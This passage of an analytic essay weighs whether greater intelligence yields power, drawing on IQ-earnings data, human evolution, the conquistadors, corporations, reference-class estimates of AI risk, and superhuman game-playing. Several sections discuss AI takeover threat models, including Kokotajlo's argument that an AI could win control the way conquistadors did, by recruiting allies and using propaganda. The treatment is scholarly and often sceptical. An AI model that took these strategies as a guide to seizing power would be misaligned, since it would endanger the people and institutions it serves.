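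The plateau hasn't appeared in neighbouring Finland or Norway. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis with Finnish military and earnings records and found that ability rose faster near the top of the earnings distribution. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings had an average test score at about the 68th percentile, while the top 1% of earners averaged the 80th. Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg then studied records of more than 350,000 men in each country. In their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), they report that the relationship between ability and earnings was steepest among the highest earners in both countries.

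Nobody has explained the difference. Terviö suggests that the Swedish and Finnish records may treat business income differently, or that some future top earners in Sweden didn't try very hard on the test. The researchers disagree less than it appears, since in all three countries the top 1% of earners score about one standard deviation above ordinary earners. They disagree about whether ability still rises with earnings at that level.

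The Swedish test is also poorly suited to studying exceptional ability. Scores are on a nine-point scale, and roughly the top 4% of men get the highest score, so a man whose ability is one in a million can get the same score as a man whose ability is one in 25.

### Differences within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in the United States in 1971, avoids this problem by giving children a test designed for much older students. Most of its participants took the SAT, a university admissions test, by about age 13. Few children that age come close to full marks, so their scores can be used to distinguish the very able from the exceptional.

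David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues followed the participants for decades. Within the top 1%, those in the highest quarter of scores were more likely than those in the lowest quarter to earn doctorates, hold patents and win tenure at a leading university. One group of 320 scored at a level that only about one child in 10,000 would reach. About 44% of them earned doctorates, compared with around 2% of Americans. So differences in ability still mattered at a level that a nine-point scale can't measure. But these children also had families and schools that entered them for a difficult test, and patents and tenure are achievements in fields where ability should matter most.

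Terviö cites work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues on Finnish men, in which about 7% of those with the highest score in visual and spatial reasoning were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

In 2021, Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris looked across a wider range of outcomes for a threshold beyond which more ability stops helping. They combined four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain and compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life. They found no such threshold, and for most outcomes a straight line fitted the data about as well as a curve. This is good evidence against a threshold in the ordinary range of ability, but weaker evidence about extreme ability, because a representative sample of that size would contain only about five people at the one-in-10,000 level.

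### The argument that ability is a minor factor

Grace accepts that intelligence helps people gain power and resources, but she doubts it is a large factor in success. As she reads the evidence, a person with an IQ of 130 (two standard deviations above average) earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than a person of average IQ. She also says that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world" and that geniuses today live much like everyone else.

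Grace also notes that the people who become rich and famous through cognitive skill are often writers, actors and comedians, who use their minds to impress an audience. Scientists and engineers, who use their minds to make decisions about the world, become very rich less often. She argues that if intelligence were so useful for strategy, using it to make decisions should pay at least as well as using it to impress people. She concedes that the pattern may be an accident of which fields give nearly all the rewards to a few winners.

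In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman expect machines to have a much greater advantage in short-term tasks than in the long-term planning that a takeover would need. They reason that if more ability to process information still brought large returns in leadership, people with far more of it than average should have a distinct advantage as chief executives and political leaders, and they don't see one. On their view, an AI that wanted power but planned no better than people do would be in the same position as the many people who already seek it.

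The Swedish data support only part of Barak and Edelman's argument. Adams and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between the traits and chief executives' pay, whereas diminishing returns to ability should flatten that relation among the ablest. The low weight on cognitive ability is better evidence for the argument, because it suggests that getting the job depends mostly on other traits. But an AI might also be better than people at what the psychologists scored.

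The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues against conflating intelligence with power in an essay. If intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, he writes, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks automated firms are more likely to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways than a single AI is to outthink everyone.

Stalin may still have needed a good deal of intelligence to rise to power. In Finland and Norway, men with the lowest scores are almost absent among top earners, while some men with high scores earn very little. We would expect this if a certain amount of ability is nearly essential for success but doesn't guarantee it.

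### Why the effect may be larger than it looks

A common objection to Grace's argument is that people are very similar. If human minds cover only a narrow part of the possible range, even a very important trait would make little difference between people. Grace replies that the human range is often wide. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale. She estimates that an amateur is between 400 and 2,800 points above a program that moves at random. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s, and Deep Blue's victory came about four decades later.

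Her reply works for chess, but it compares the range of human ability with the range below it. The objection is about abilities above the human range, and how far those can extend depends on the task.

Selection can also hide the effect of ability. Statisticians measure how closely two things go together with a correlation, which is 0 when there is no straight-line relation and 1 when the relation is perfect. Suppose that the correlation between ability and performance in the whole population is r, and that an employer hires people whose ability varies only u times as much as the population's. If nothing else changes, the correlation among those hired is

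r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.5 and u = 0.4, the correlation falls to about 0.22, although ability helps each person as much as before. The employer may also hire some people for their ability and others for their charm or connections, which weakens the correlation further. This is a good reason to distrust impressions of how much ability matters among colleagues in a selective profession, but it is not a strong objection to the conscript data, because they include nearly all men.

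Income is another source of error because it measures people's pay rather than their effect on the world. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) used Swedish and American data to study the large rise in finance wages. They found no evidence that the talent of finance workers had improved, either on average or at the top. A study that used income to measure success would count the rise in wages as a rise in achievement.

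By contrast, inventors' earnings usually understate the value of their work. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If so, an inventor who earns an extra $18,500 may have produced benefits worth more than $800,000 to other people. Grace's scientists are less rich than her comedians partly because a scientist can't charge everyone who uses a discovery, while a comedian can charge for every seat.

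### What a correlation of 0.3 implies

Even a modest correlation can matter a great deal at the extremes. If ability and outcome both follow a bell curve and we measure each in standard deviations from the average, then

expected outcome = correlation × ability.

With a correlation of 0.3, a person two standard deviations above average in ability has an expected outcome 0.6 above average. That is better than about 73% of people, which is good but hardly outsized. Ability accounts for only 9% of the variation in outcomes (0.3 squared), so individual results differ widely:

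| Ability, in standard deviations above average | Expected outcome | Chance of an outcome at least 2 above average | Chance of an outcome at least 3 above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.8% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 7.1% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 20% | 3.0% |

A person two standard deviations above the mean is about four times as likely as an average person to reach the first of these levels of success, and about seven times as likely to reach the second. Most very able people still reach neither.

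The same formula can predict ability from income. The median head of a large Swedish company has a higher income than 99.9% of the population, which puts him about 3.1 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.3, his expected ability would be 0.93 standard deviations above average, or higher than about 82% of people. Adams and colleagues observed 83%. A weak, steady relation between ability and income is therefore enough to explain chief executives' modest scores, without supposing that ability stops helping at some point.

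### Why the line stops

The same formula gives a reassuring but meaningless result for an AI. It would give a system ten standard deviations above average an expected outcome of 3.0, slightly below that of the head of a large Swedish company.

There are no data on performance at levels of ability far above the human range. If ability follows a bell curve, the most able of eight billion people would be only about 6.3 standard deviations above average. Researchers have measured the relationship between ability and performance mostly from two standard deviations below average to two above. Even if the relationship is a straight line over that range, it could flatten or turn sharply upwards at higher levels. It would flatten if the task left little room for improvement. It could turn upwards if some problems require more ability than any person has, because everyone would score zero on those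 problems.

The IQ scale is also hard to extend beyond the human range. Test designers rank people and then assign scores that follow a bell curve. A score measures how rare a performance is among people, not an amount of thinking, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Once a system outperforms everyone, there is no higher rank to convert into a score, so "ten standard deviations above average" doesn't describe any particular ability.

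A correlation also depends on the population in which it was measured. In Sweden, men with high scores still had one body, one career and about the same working hours as their neighbours, and luck, family and temperament varied by the amounts usual in Sweden. An AI might run as thousands of copies, and it might have no legal right to own a company. The formula doesn't account for either difference, so the human data can't show whether greatly superhuman ability would have small or large effects.

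### John von Neumann

The mathematician John von Neumann is a good test of how much an exceptional individual can do. The physicist Eugene Wigner, a Nobel laureate who had known him since school, said he had never met anyone with as quick a mind. Von Neumann proved the central theorem of game theory in 1928, and in 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the book that established the field. He gave quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical basis. During the Second World War he helped design the explosive lenses that compressed the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. His 1945 report on EDVAC, a planned computer, described a machine that keeps its program and data in the same memory, as most computers still do.

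Most of this work didn't depend on von Neumann alone, because other people were close to the same results. Paul Dirac had already published a less rigorous version of quantum mechanics that physicists could use. Seth Neddermeyer was working on implosion at Los Alamos before von Neumann got involved, and the Hiroshima bomb didn't use implosion. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, the engineers behind EDVAC, had been considering stored programs before von Neumann joined their discussions, and Alan Turing had described a universal computing machine in 1936. Stored-program computers would probably have appeared within a few years without him, though perhaps with more patents and less sharing of designs.

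Game theory might have been delayed longer. Émile Borel had studied the same problem in the early 1920s but doubted that it had a general solution, and nobody else seems to have been close to writing the 1944 book. The delay could have been a decade or more, though any such estimate is a guess.

Grace uses von Neumann to argue that one superhuman mind wouldn't make the rest of humanity obsolete. She points out that even with his help, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years. She finds it plausible that the project would have taken twice as much labour without certain individuals, but suspects that these were mainly the people who ran it. Von Neumann's record outside the project is more impressive, because he advanced several unrelated fields by years. These were large effects on those fields, and we could learn almost nothing about them from his income.

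Von Neumann had less control over what governments did. He led a committee that helped speed up the American missile programme, and he later joined the Atomic Energy Commission, so his advice carried weight. But he also favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, which the United States never launched.

Grace thinks that AI systems with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could. Von Neumann's life is evidence only for the first judgement. He had one career and couldn't work on implosion and computers at the same time, but a thousand copies of him could have.

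## Human dominance, conquest and large organisations

People differ from one another far less than they differ from other animals, and humans now decide what happens to most other species. Writers on AI risk often treat this as a precedent for what a superhuman system could do. They also point to the small bands of Europeans who overthrew empires in the sixteenth century, and to organisations that achieve things no individual could. The effects were large in all these cases, but people disagree about how much of them intelligence caused.

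### Humans and other apes

The usual argument starts from how similar we are to chimpanzees. The two lineages split only six or seven million years ago, and a human brain has the same basic layout as a chimpanzee's, though it is about three times as large. Yet people farm nearly half of the world's habitable land, while a few hundred thousand chimpanzees live in forests that people could clear. Bostrom, quoted in Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, attributes our dominance to our brains. Gorillas are stronger than we are, but their fate now depends more on us than on the gorillas themselves. If machines exceeded us in general intelligence, our fate could depend on them in the same way.

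The rule that a cleverer species controls the others rests on one example, humans. Grace points out that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them, and Carlsmith that chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Either people crossed a threshold that no other animal has reached, or their advantage came from something else. Brain size alone can't explain it, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as ours. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to rank species on a single scale.

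The leading alternative is cumulative culture, in which people learn what earlier generations worked out, add a little, and pass on the result. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich used lost explorers as evidence for it in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. In the 1840s, ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships in the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men died. They were no less intelligent than the Inuit who raised families in the same region, but they had never learned to hunt seals through the ice or build snow houses. A community can also lose skills without its members becoming less intelligent. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many older Inuit in northwestern Greenland, and the survivors didn't know how to make kayaks or bows. The community went without both for about 40 years, until migrants from Baffin Island taught them how to make them again.

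Grace makes the argument by imagining Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Intelligence produced much of what Bob enjoys, but it was mostly other people's intelligence. He also benefits from banks, the internet and other means of coordinating with strangers. Grace estimates that human-level intelligence without culture achieves "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

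Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested which abilities make culture possible. Even small children should do better than apes at every kind of problem if people simply have more general intelligence, but mainly at social problems if people evolved special skills for learning from each other. The researchers gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half, who had not yet learned to read or started school. The tests took five hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. Some tasks concerned space, quantity and causality, such as working out what had made a sound, while others involved copying a solution or communicating without words, according to Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*.

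Herrmann and colleagues found that the children and the chimpanzees both solved about 68% of the physical problems, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social problems, the children got about 74% right, roughly twice the score of either ape species.

This is good evidence that the human advantage in social learning appears first. Adult humans may still reason about the physical world better than chimpanzees, because the human brain keeps developing for many years after age two. The experimenters were also human, which may have made the social tasks easier for the children. Learning from others is itself a cognitive ability, so the cultural explanation narrows Bostrom's argument to one kind of intelligence but doesn't refute it.

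### Why the effects came so late

Large brains alone did not lead people to transform the world quickly. Fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco show that people had brains about as large as ours roughly 300,000 years ago. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, but they remained few in number until they died out. People's first large effect was probably on other big animals. Freitas-Groff uses an estimate that half of the world's large land animal species went extinct shortly after people arrived, between about 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, although a changing climate may also have contributed. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and the Industrial Revolution less than 300 years ago.

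One explanation is that knowledge compounds slowly. If each generation adds 0.1% to what people know, knowledge doubles every 693 generations, or about 17,000 years at 25 years per generation. After 300,000 years, half of everything people know would date from the last 17,000. Actual growth was probably slower at first and faster later, because larger populations contain more inventors. Another explanation is climate, since farming began independently in several regions after the last ice age gave way to warmer and more stable conditions.

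The delay is strong evidence that a human-level mind doesn't transform its surroundings on its own. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a language model starts with much of what people have written down. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at extracting this knowledge and at coordinating with each other. But some knowledge isn't in any text. People learn customs by copying their neighbours, and a factory contains solutions its owner may never have seen in writing.

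Grace also argues that people's power depends on whether others employ them, pay them and listen to them, and humans might not grant an AI these advantages. Even if they did, a system twice as clever as any person would get a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology twice as good. She makes an exception for problems that nobody can solve, because the first system to solve one surpasses all of humanity at that task, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician.

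### Conquest by small forces

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that a small group can conquer much larger societies without an overwhelming advantage. It disputes the idea that an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, notes that he is not a historian.

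Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. He then marched to the coast, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and recruited the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the capital with heavy losses. Cortés returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and took the city.

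The Inca Empire was even larger. Francisco Pizarro entered it in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor, Atahualpa, at a supposedly peaceful meeting, and gave orders through him for months before killing him. The Spanish then ruled through puppet emperors while they put down rebellions, and did not gain full control until 1572.

The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. From 1506 he seized ports around the Indian Ocean, fighting states that were much richer than Portugal and sometimes had more cannons than he did. In 1513 he failed to capture Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and merchants went on shipping spices by that route. Kokotajlo therefore overstates Afonso's success when he writes that Afonso had completed his plan to control the ocean's trade by that year.

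Kokotajlo thinks that better technology explains only part of the conquistadors' success. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, he doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the Europeans also had strategic and diplomatic cunning, which they had gained through experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been capturing African ports for about a century. In a talk published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a process of getting people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the attacker never has to fight everyone at once. He thinks an AI could do the same with somewhat better military software and propaganda, without exotic weapons.

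Kokotajlo may underestimate the Spaniards' advantage in weapons. His post describes the Aztecs and the Spanish as similar medieval civilisations, but European armies had used iron for more than 2,000 years, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had no steel and had never faced cavalry. He points out in the talk that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was almost as good, and that Cortés's men were nearly annihilated several times.

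### Disease and local allies

Historians such as Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond give much more weight to disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with the force sent to arrest Cortés. It struck Tenochtitlan after the Spaniards fled and before they returned, and it killed Moctezuma's successor within months. Most of the Spaniards were immune. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the emperor and his chosen heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war.

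Kokotajlo responded to his critics by adding that his conclusion applied "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew the qualification after reading three histories. In the comments on a copy of the post, he notes that Cortés had already captured the emperor and found allies before smallpox arrived, that the disease also killed Cortés's allies, and that a huge army still defended the capital in 1521. Afonso won without any epidemic. These are good replies about Mexico, but in Peru disease helped create the division that Pizarro exploited. Afonso is also an imperfect comparison, because he wanted to hold ports and didn't try to conquer whole empires. Kokotajlo allows that disease may have helped the Spanish dominate their former allies after the Aztecs fell.

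Local allies did most of the fighting. By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up about 0.5% to 1.2% of the army that took Tenochtitlan. The historian Matthew Restall stresses in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the peoples of Mexico were rivals who sought allies against each other. Tlaxcala, the city-state that helped Cortés most, had been fighting the Aztecs for decades, so its leaders could reasonably see him as useful in their own war. After the victory, the Spanish left many local rulers in place and collected tribute through existing systems.

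We can't say what share of these conquests was due to better strategy. Much of the evidence comes from the conquerors, who had good reason to exaggerate their own cleverness. Gardiner warns in *The Aztec Empire* that they portrayed their project as a just war and the native people as childlike.

Kokotajlo also chose successful cases. He argues that failures were few, and recalls perhaps a dozen expeditions in the Americas that found little and starved. In one failed expedition, Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them survived. An advantage in experience can also disappear once the other side has gained some. In Chile, the Mapuche killed Pedro de Valdivia, one of Pizarro's former officers, in 1553. Their leader, Lautaro, had learned Spanish methods while working as Valdivia's servant, and the Mapuche stayed independent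 for about three centuries.

We have no reason to think that the conquistadors were more intelligent than the people they conquered. Pizarro couldn't read. But they knew about earlier conquests, and their opponents had never met anyone like them. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI the same benefits as experience, which is plausible, but the conquests don't test it. They are better evidence that a small group with modest advantages can take control of a divided society while its allies do most of the fighting. The individual conquerors didn't keep control for long, though. Followers of a rival murdered Pizarro in 1541, and the Spanish Crown sent its own officials to govern Mexico in place of Cortés.

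### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the clearest case of an organisation using concentrated mental work to produce a very large effect. The US Army took charge of it in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of what the United States spent on the war, and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people. Japan surrendered within days, although historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed compared with the Soviet declaration of war. The United States remained the only nuclear power until 1949.

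A small number of people did much of the essential thinking. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, calculated in a few pages that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. The true figure was much higher, and the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, but their memorandum helped persuade governments that a bomb was feasible. The bottleneck was making the material. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford used more than 80% of the money, while Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, used about 4%.

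The project could therefore have saved little with a faster design team, but it might have saved a great deal with a better idea about how to make the material. It dropped its work on centrifuges, which engineers later used to enrich uranium with a few per cent of the electricity that Oak Ridge's main method needed.

Grace uses the project's size to argue that one superhuman mind wouldn't outdo a whole society. She writes that anyone who expects an entity somewhat smarter than a person to build better weapons than the project did is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand". That figure overstates how much thinking the project took, because most of the workers were building or running plants. But it also understates the difficulty for an AI, which would need people or machines to do the physical work even if it could run many copies of itself.

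### Corporations

Large organisations already outperform individuals at many tasks. Grace tests the standard argument for AI catastrophe by replacing AI systems with corporations. In her version, corporations pursue goals that don't quite match what people want, nobody knows how to give them better ones, and they are far more capable than any individual. By the same reasoning, they should take control of the future. Corporations do cause serious problems, but few people think they will wipe out humanity, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

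At least one corporation did take control of a large territory. The East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey in 1757 with about 3,000 soldiers against perhaps 50,000, mainly because the ruler's commander, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to change sides. By 1765 the company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it went on to rule much of India until the British government took over its territories in 1858.

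One objection to Grace's comparison is that corporations consist of people. Employees can refuse orders, resign or talk to journalists, and a company that set out to destroy humanity would be asking them to help kill their own families. Managers, shareholders and customers would have similar reasons to oppose it. The objection is strong because an organisation made up of AI systems might lack this restraint.

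Corporations are also poorly coordinated. Their members have their own ambitions and can share what they know only by talking and writing. As a result, a large group can perform worse than its best member. In 1999, more than 50,000 people voted on moves in an online chess game against Kasparov, and he won. Copies of an AI could share information much faster and might all have the same goal. A third objection is that corporations aren't clever enough.

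Grace accepts that any of these differences might explain why corporations haven't taken over. But she says anyone making the argument about AI would then have to show that AI systems will be free of human restraint, much better coordinated than a company, or much more capable than one, since human success doesn't establish any of this.

### Turning precedents into probabilities

Freitas-Groff tries to turn such comparisons into numbers. He looks for reference classes, sets of past events that the arrival of superhuman AGI might resemble, and uses how often they ended badly as a starting estimate. He calls the work "a rough, non-academic exercise" and expects readers to adjust the results. One set of estimates is for human extinction, and the other is for the share of humanity's resources that AI would control. His weighted averages for the first 50 years after such a system arrives are:

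| Reference class | Human extinction | Resources under AI control |
|---|---|---|
| New species with much greater abilities | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% | No estimate |
| Governments and corporations | No estimate | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% (the chance that an invention transforms the world) |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | No estimate |

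The 30.5% average can't be right, because the lowest estimate in it is 34.3%. The other figures depend heavily on choices within each class. For species, Freitas-Groff starts with the half of megafauna species that disappeared after people arrived, which suggests a 50% chance of extinction. But the other great apes are also intelligent, and as far as he knows none has driven another species extinct. The average falls to 6.25% if the class includes all eight great ape species, and to 0.11% if it includes all 450 primate species.

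Another difficulty is how to measure time. No species went extinct because of humans in the first 50 years of human existence, so a comparison in calendar years gives an estimate of zero. Freitas-Groff also compares the amount of computation: 50 years of advanced AI could match everything that human brains had computed by the time of the extinctions, so the full historical rate would apply. He gives the two measures equal weight when he estimates control of resources, which halves the result.

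Estimates of how much organisations control depend on what counts as control. Governments own about 9% of the world's assets, but 99.9% of people are citizens of some state.

For inventions, the problem is that none has ever caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical method for events that haven't happened yet, which gives the next threatening invention a probability of

1 / (2 + 2n),

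where n is the number of earlier inventions that could have seemed equally threatening. If there were seven, the chance is about 6%. If there were 81, it is about 0.6%. The historical record is the same in both cases, and only the judgement about which inventions seemed threatening has changed.

Across all the classes, his starting probabilities of human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and average between 0.03% and 4% depending on how he combines them. His estimates of AI's share of resources range from 5% to 60%, and average about 16% to 26%. He gives the most weight to the class of new species and concludes that the more we rely on what humans did to other animals, the more we should worry about AI. All the high estimates of extinction in that class come from a single species.

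## Games and mathematics

Weapons, disease and local allies helped the conquistadors, so nobody can say how much of their success came from strategy. In chess and Go, both sides start with the same resources, and over a whole match almost all of the difference in results comes from skill. Machines have played better than every human at chess for about 20 years and at Go for about ten, and hardly anyone disputes this. In 2026, AI systems also began to settle mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades.

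### Chess and Go

Kasparov beat the chess computer Deep Blue by 4 points to 2 in 1996 and lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. That narrow win left room for doubt, but in 2006 the program Deep Fritz, running on ordinary PC hardware, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik by 4 to 2. Go took longer because it has far more legal moves and it is harder to tell from a position who is ahead. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by 4 to 1 in March 2016, and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by 3 to 0 in May 2017. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

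Chess players measure such gaps with a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human chess player, has a rating of about 2,840. The chess engine Stockfish is rated about 3,650 on a widely used list, roughly 800 points higher. That gap gives Stockfish an expected score of 1 / (1 + 0.01), or 0.99, per game. In a hundred games Carlsen could expect about one point, perhaps from two draws. This is approximate because engine ratings come from games between engines, which hardly ever play people under tournament conditions.

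A chess rating measures results against opponents and doesn't show how close a player is to perfect play. The best engines draw most of their games with each other from the normal starting position, so organisers of engine tournaments use lopsided openings to get decisive results. There may therefore be little room to improve on today's engines, although they are far stronger than people.

### What changed for the players

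Professional chess players now prepare their openings with engines and check their games against them afterwards. Cheating has also become easier, since a phone can beat the world champion. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis was photographed in a toilet cubicle with a phone during a tournament in Strasbourg. He admitted cheating, and the international chess federation banned him for six years. Many organisers now scan players for devices and delay the broadcast of moves.

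The best evidence of a wider change comes from Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It used a Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. Players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and their new moves were better than before.

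Professionals did learn from the machines, but the size of the improvement is less certain. The program supplies the measure of improvement, so a player who memorises the openings it rates highly will score well. The study also compares different periods, without a control group of professionals who didn't use AI.

These effects are large within the field, since nearly every professional now works differently. Effects outside the field are hard to find. Chess became much more popular in 2020, but lockdowns and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* probably contributed more than engines did.

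### Why a win stays on the board

A chess engine receives a position and returns a move. The rules define every legal move, and none of them affects anything except the board. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few real tasks are like this. A general or a company director has to discover their options and can't go back and decide differently.

Winning a game doesn't give an engine anything it could use elsewhere. Beating Ke Jie brought AlphaGo no money, allies or computers. Its owner gained prestige and experience with the learning methods, which engineers could apply to other problems. Those benefits came from the research behind the program and would have been much the same if AlphaGo had lost narrowly.

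### Playing with fewer pieces

Arguments about AI takeover often depend on whether a smarter side can win with fewer resources. Handicap chess tests this by having the engine start without some of its pieces. A knight is worth about three pawns, and between strong players, the one with an extra knight normally wins.

| Year | Engine and opponent | Opponent's rating | Engine's handicap | Starting time per player | Result |
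|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Rybka against Jaan Ehlvest | About 2,600 | A pawn | 45 minutes | Rybka won 5½–2½ |
| 2016 | Komodo against Hikaru Nakamura | About 2,790 | Small handicaps that varied, such as a pawn | 45 minutes | Komodo won 2½–1½ |
| 2020 | Komodo against David Smerdon | About 2,500 | A knight | 15 minutes | Smerdon won 5–1 |

The knight was worth nearly 1,200 Elo points, roughly estimated, which is more than the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish. Smerdon scored five points out of six, the expected score for a player with a lead of about 280 points, while Komodo would have been about 900 points ahead of him without a handicap. Six games are too few for a precise estimate.

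Engines have since become better at playing with a piece missing. An ordinary engine calculates as if its opponent will find the best reply, so when it starts without a knight it rates every position as losing and has little basis for choosing between them. Developers of the engine Leela Chess Zero trained versions that account for human mistakes and avoid exchanging pieces. Starting without a knight, these versions have beaten grandmasters in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. Starting without a queen, they can beat many club players. People do better with more time because they make fewer mistakes.

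Go professionals have also played programs with a handicap in the human's favor. In January 2018 Ke Jie started with two extra stones and still lost to Fine Art, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent. Lee Sedol played two games with the same handicap against the Korean program HanDol in December 2019 and won one.

Skill can thus make up for a moderate disadvantage against the best players and a severe one against weaker players in fast games. But no amount of skill can save a lone king from a king and queen, and an AI system with no money, machines or helpers might be in a comparable position. Chess also understates what skill can do in one respect, because a chess player can't recruit the opponent's pieces the way Cortés recruited the soldiers sent to arrest him.

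### Gaps in superhuman play

A program can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained an attacking program by having it play many games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and rewarding it for each win. KataGo could not learn from these games.

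The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings but lost to human amateurs. Its main method was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surround that ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late to save its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and, without a computer's help during play, won 14 of 15 games against a program built on KataGo.

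Later defences helped but did not remove the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues tested three: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but new attackers trained against each defended program won roughly 80% to 90% of their games, mostly with variations on the same ring.

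This is a reason to doubt that an AI system that outperforms people in most situations would be reliable in all of them. It is weaker evidence that people could defeat a hostile system, because the attackers practised at length against a program that never changed, and people might not get that chance against a real opponent.

### From tests to open problems

Mathematics resembles chess in that the rules are exact and a computer can check the result. Howlett reports in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that one mathematician compared an AI proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. But people can use a theorem in other work, which they can't do with a won game.

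The hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of problems from the research institute Epoch AI, was meant to take professional mathematicians a long time. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of a corrected set of 43 problems, a score of 97.6%. This is a very strong result, but the problem writers already knew the answers.

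In 2026, AI systems settled open problems, several of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In May, an OpenAI model disproved his 80-year-old conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Around the start of August, OpenAI released ten more results from Astra and described them in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. They resolve two more Erdős problems, numbers 146 and 180.

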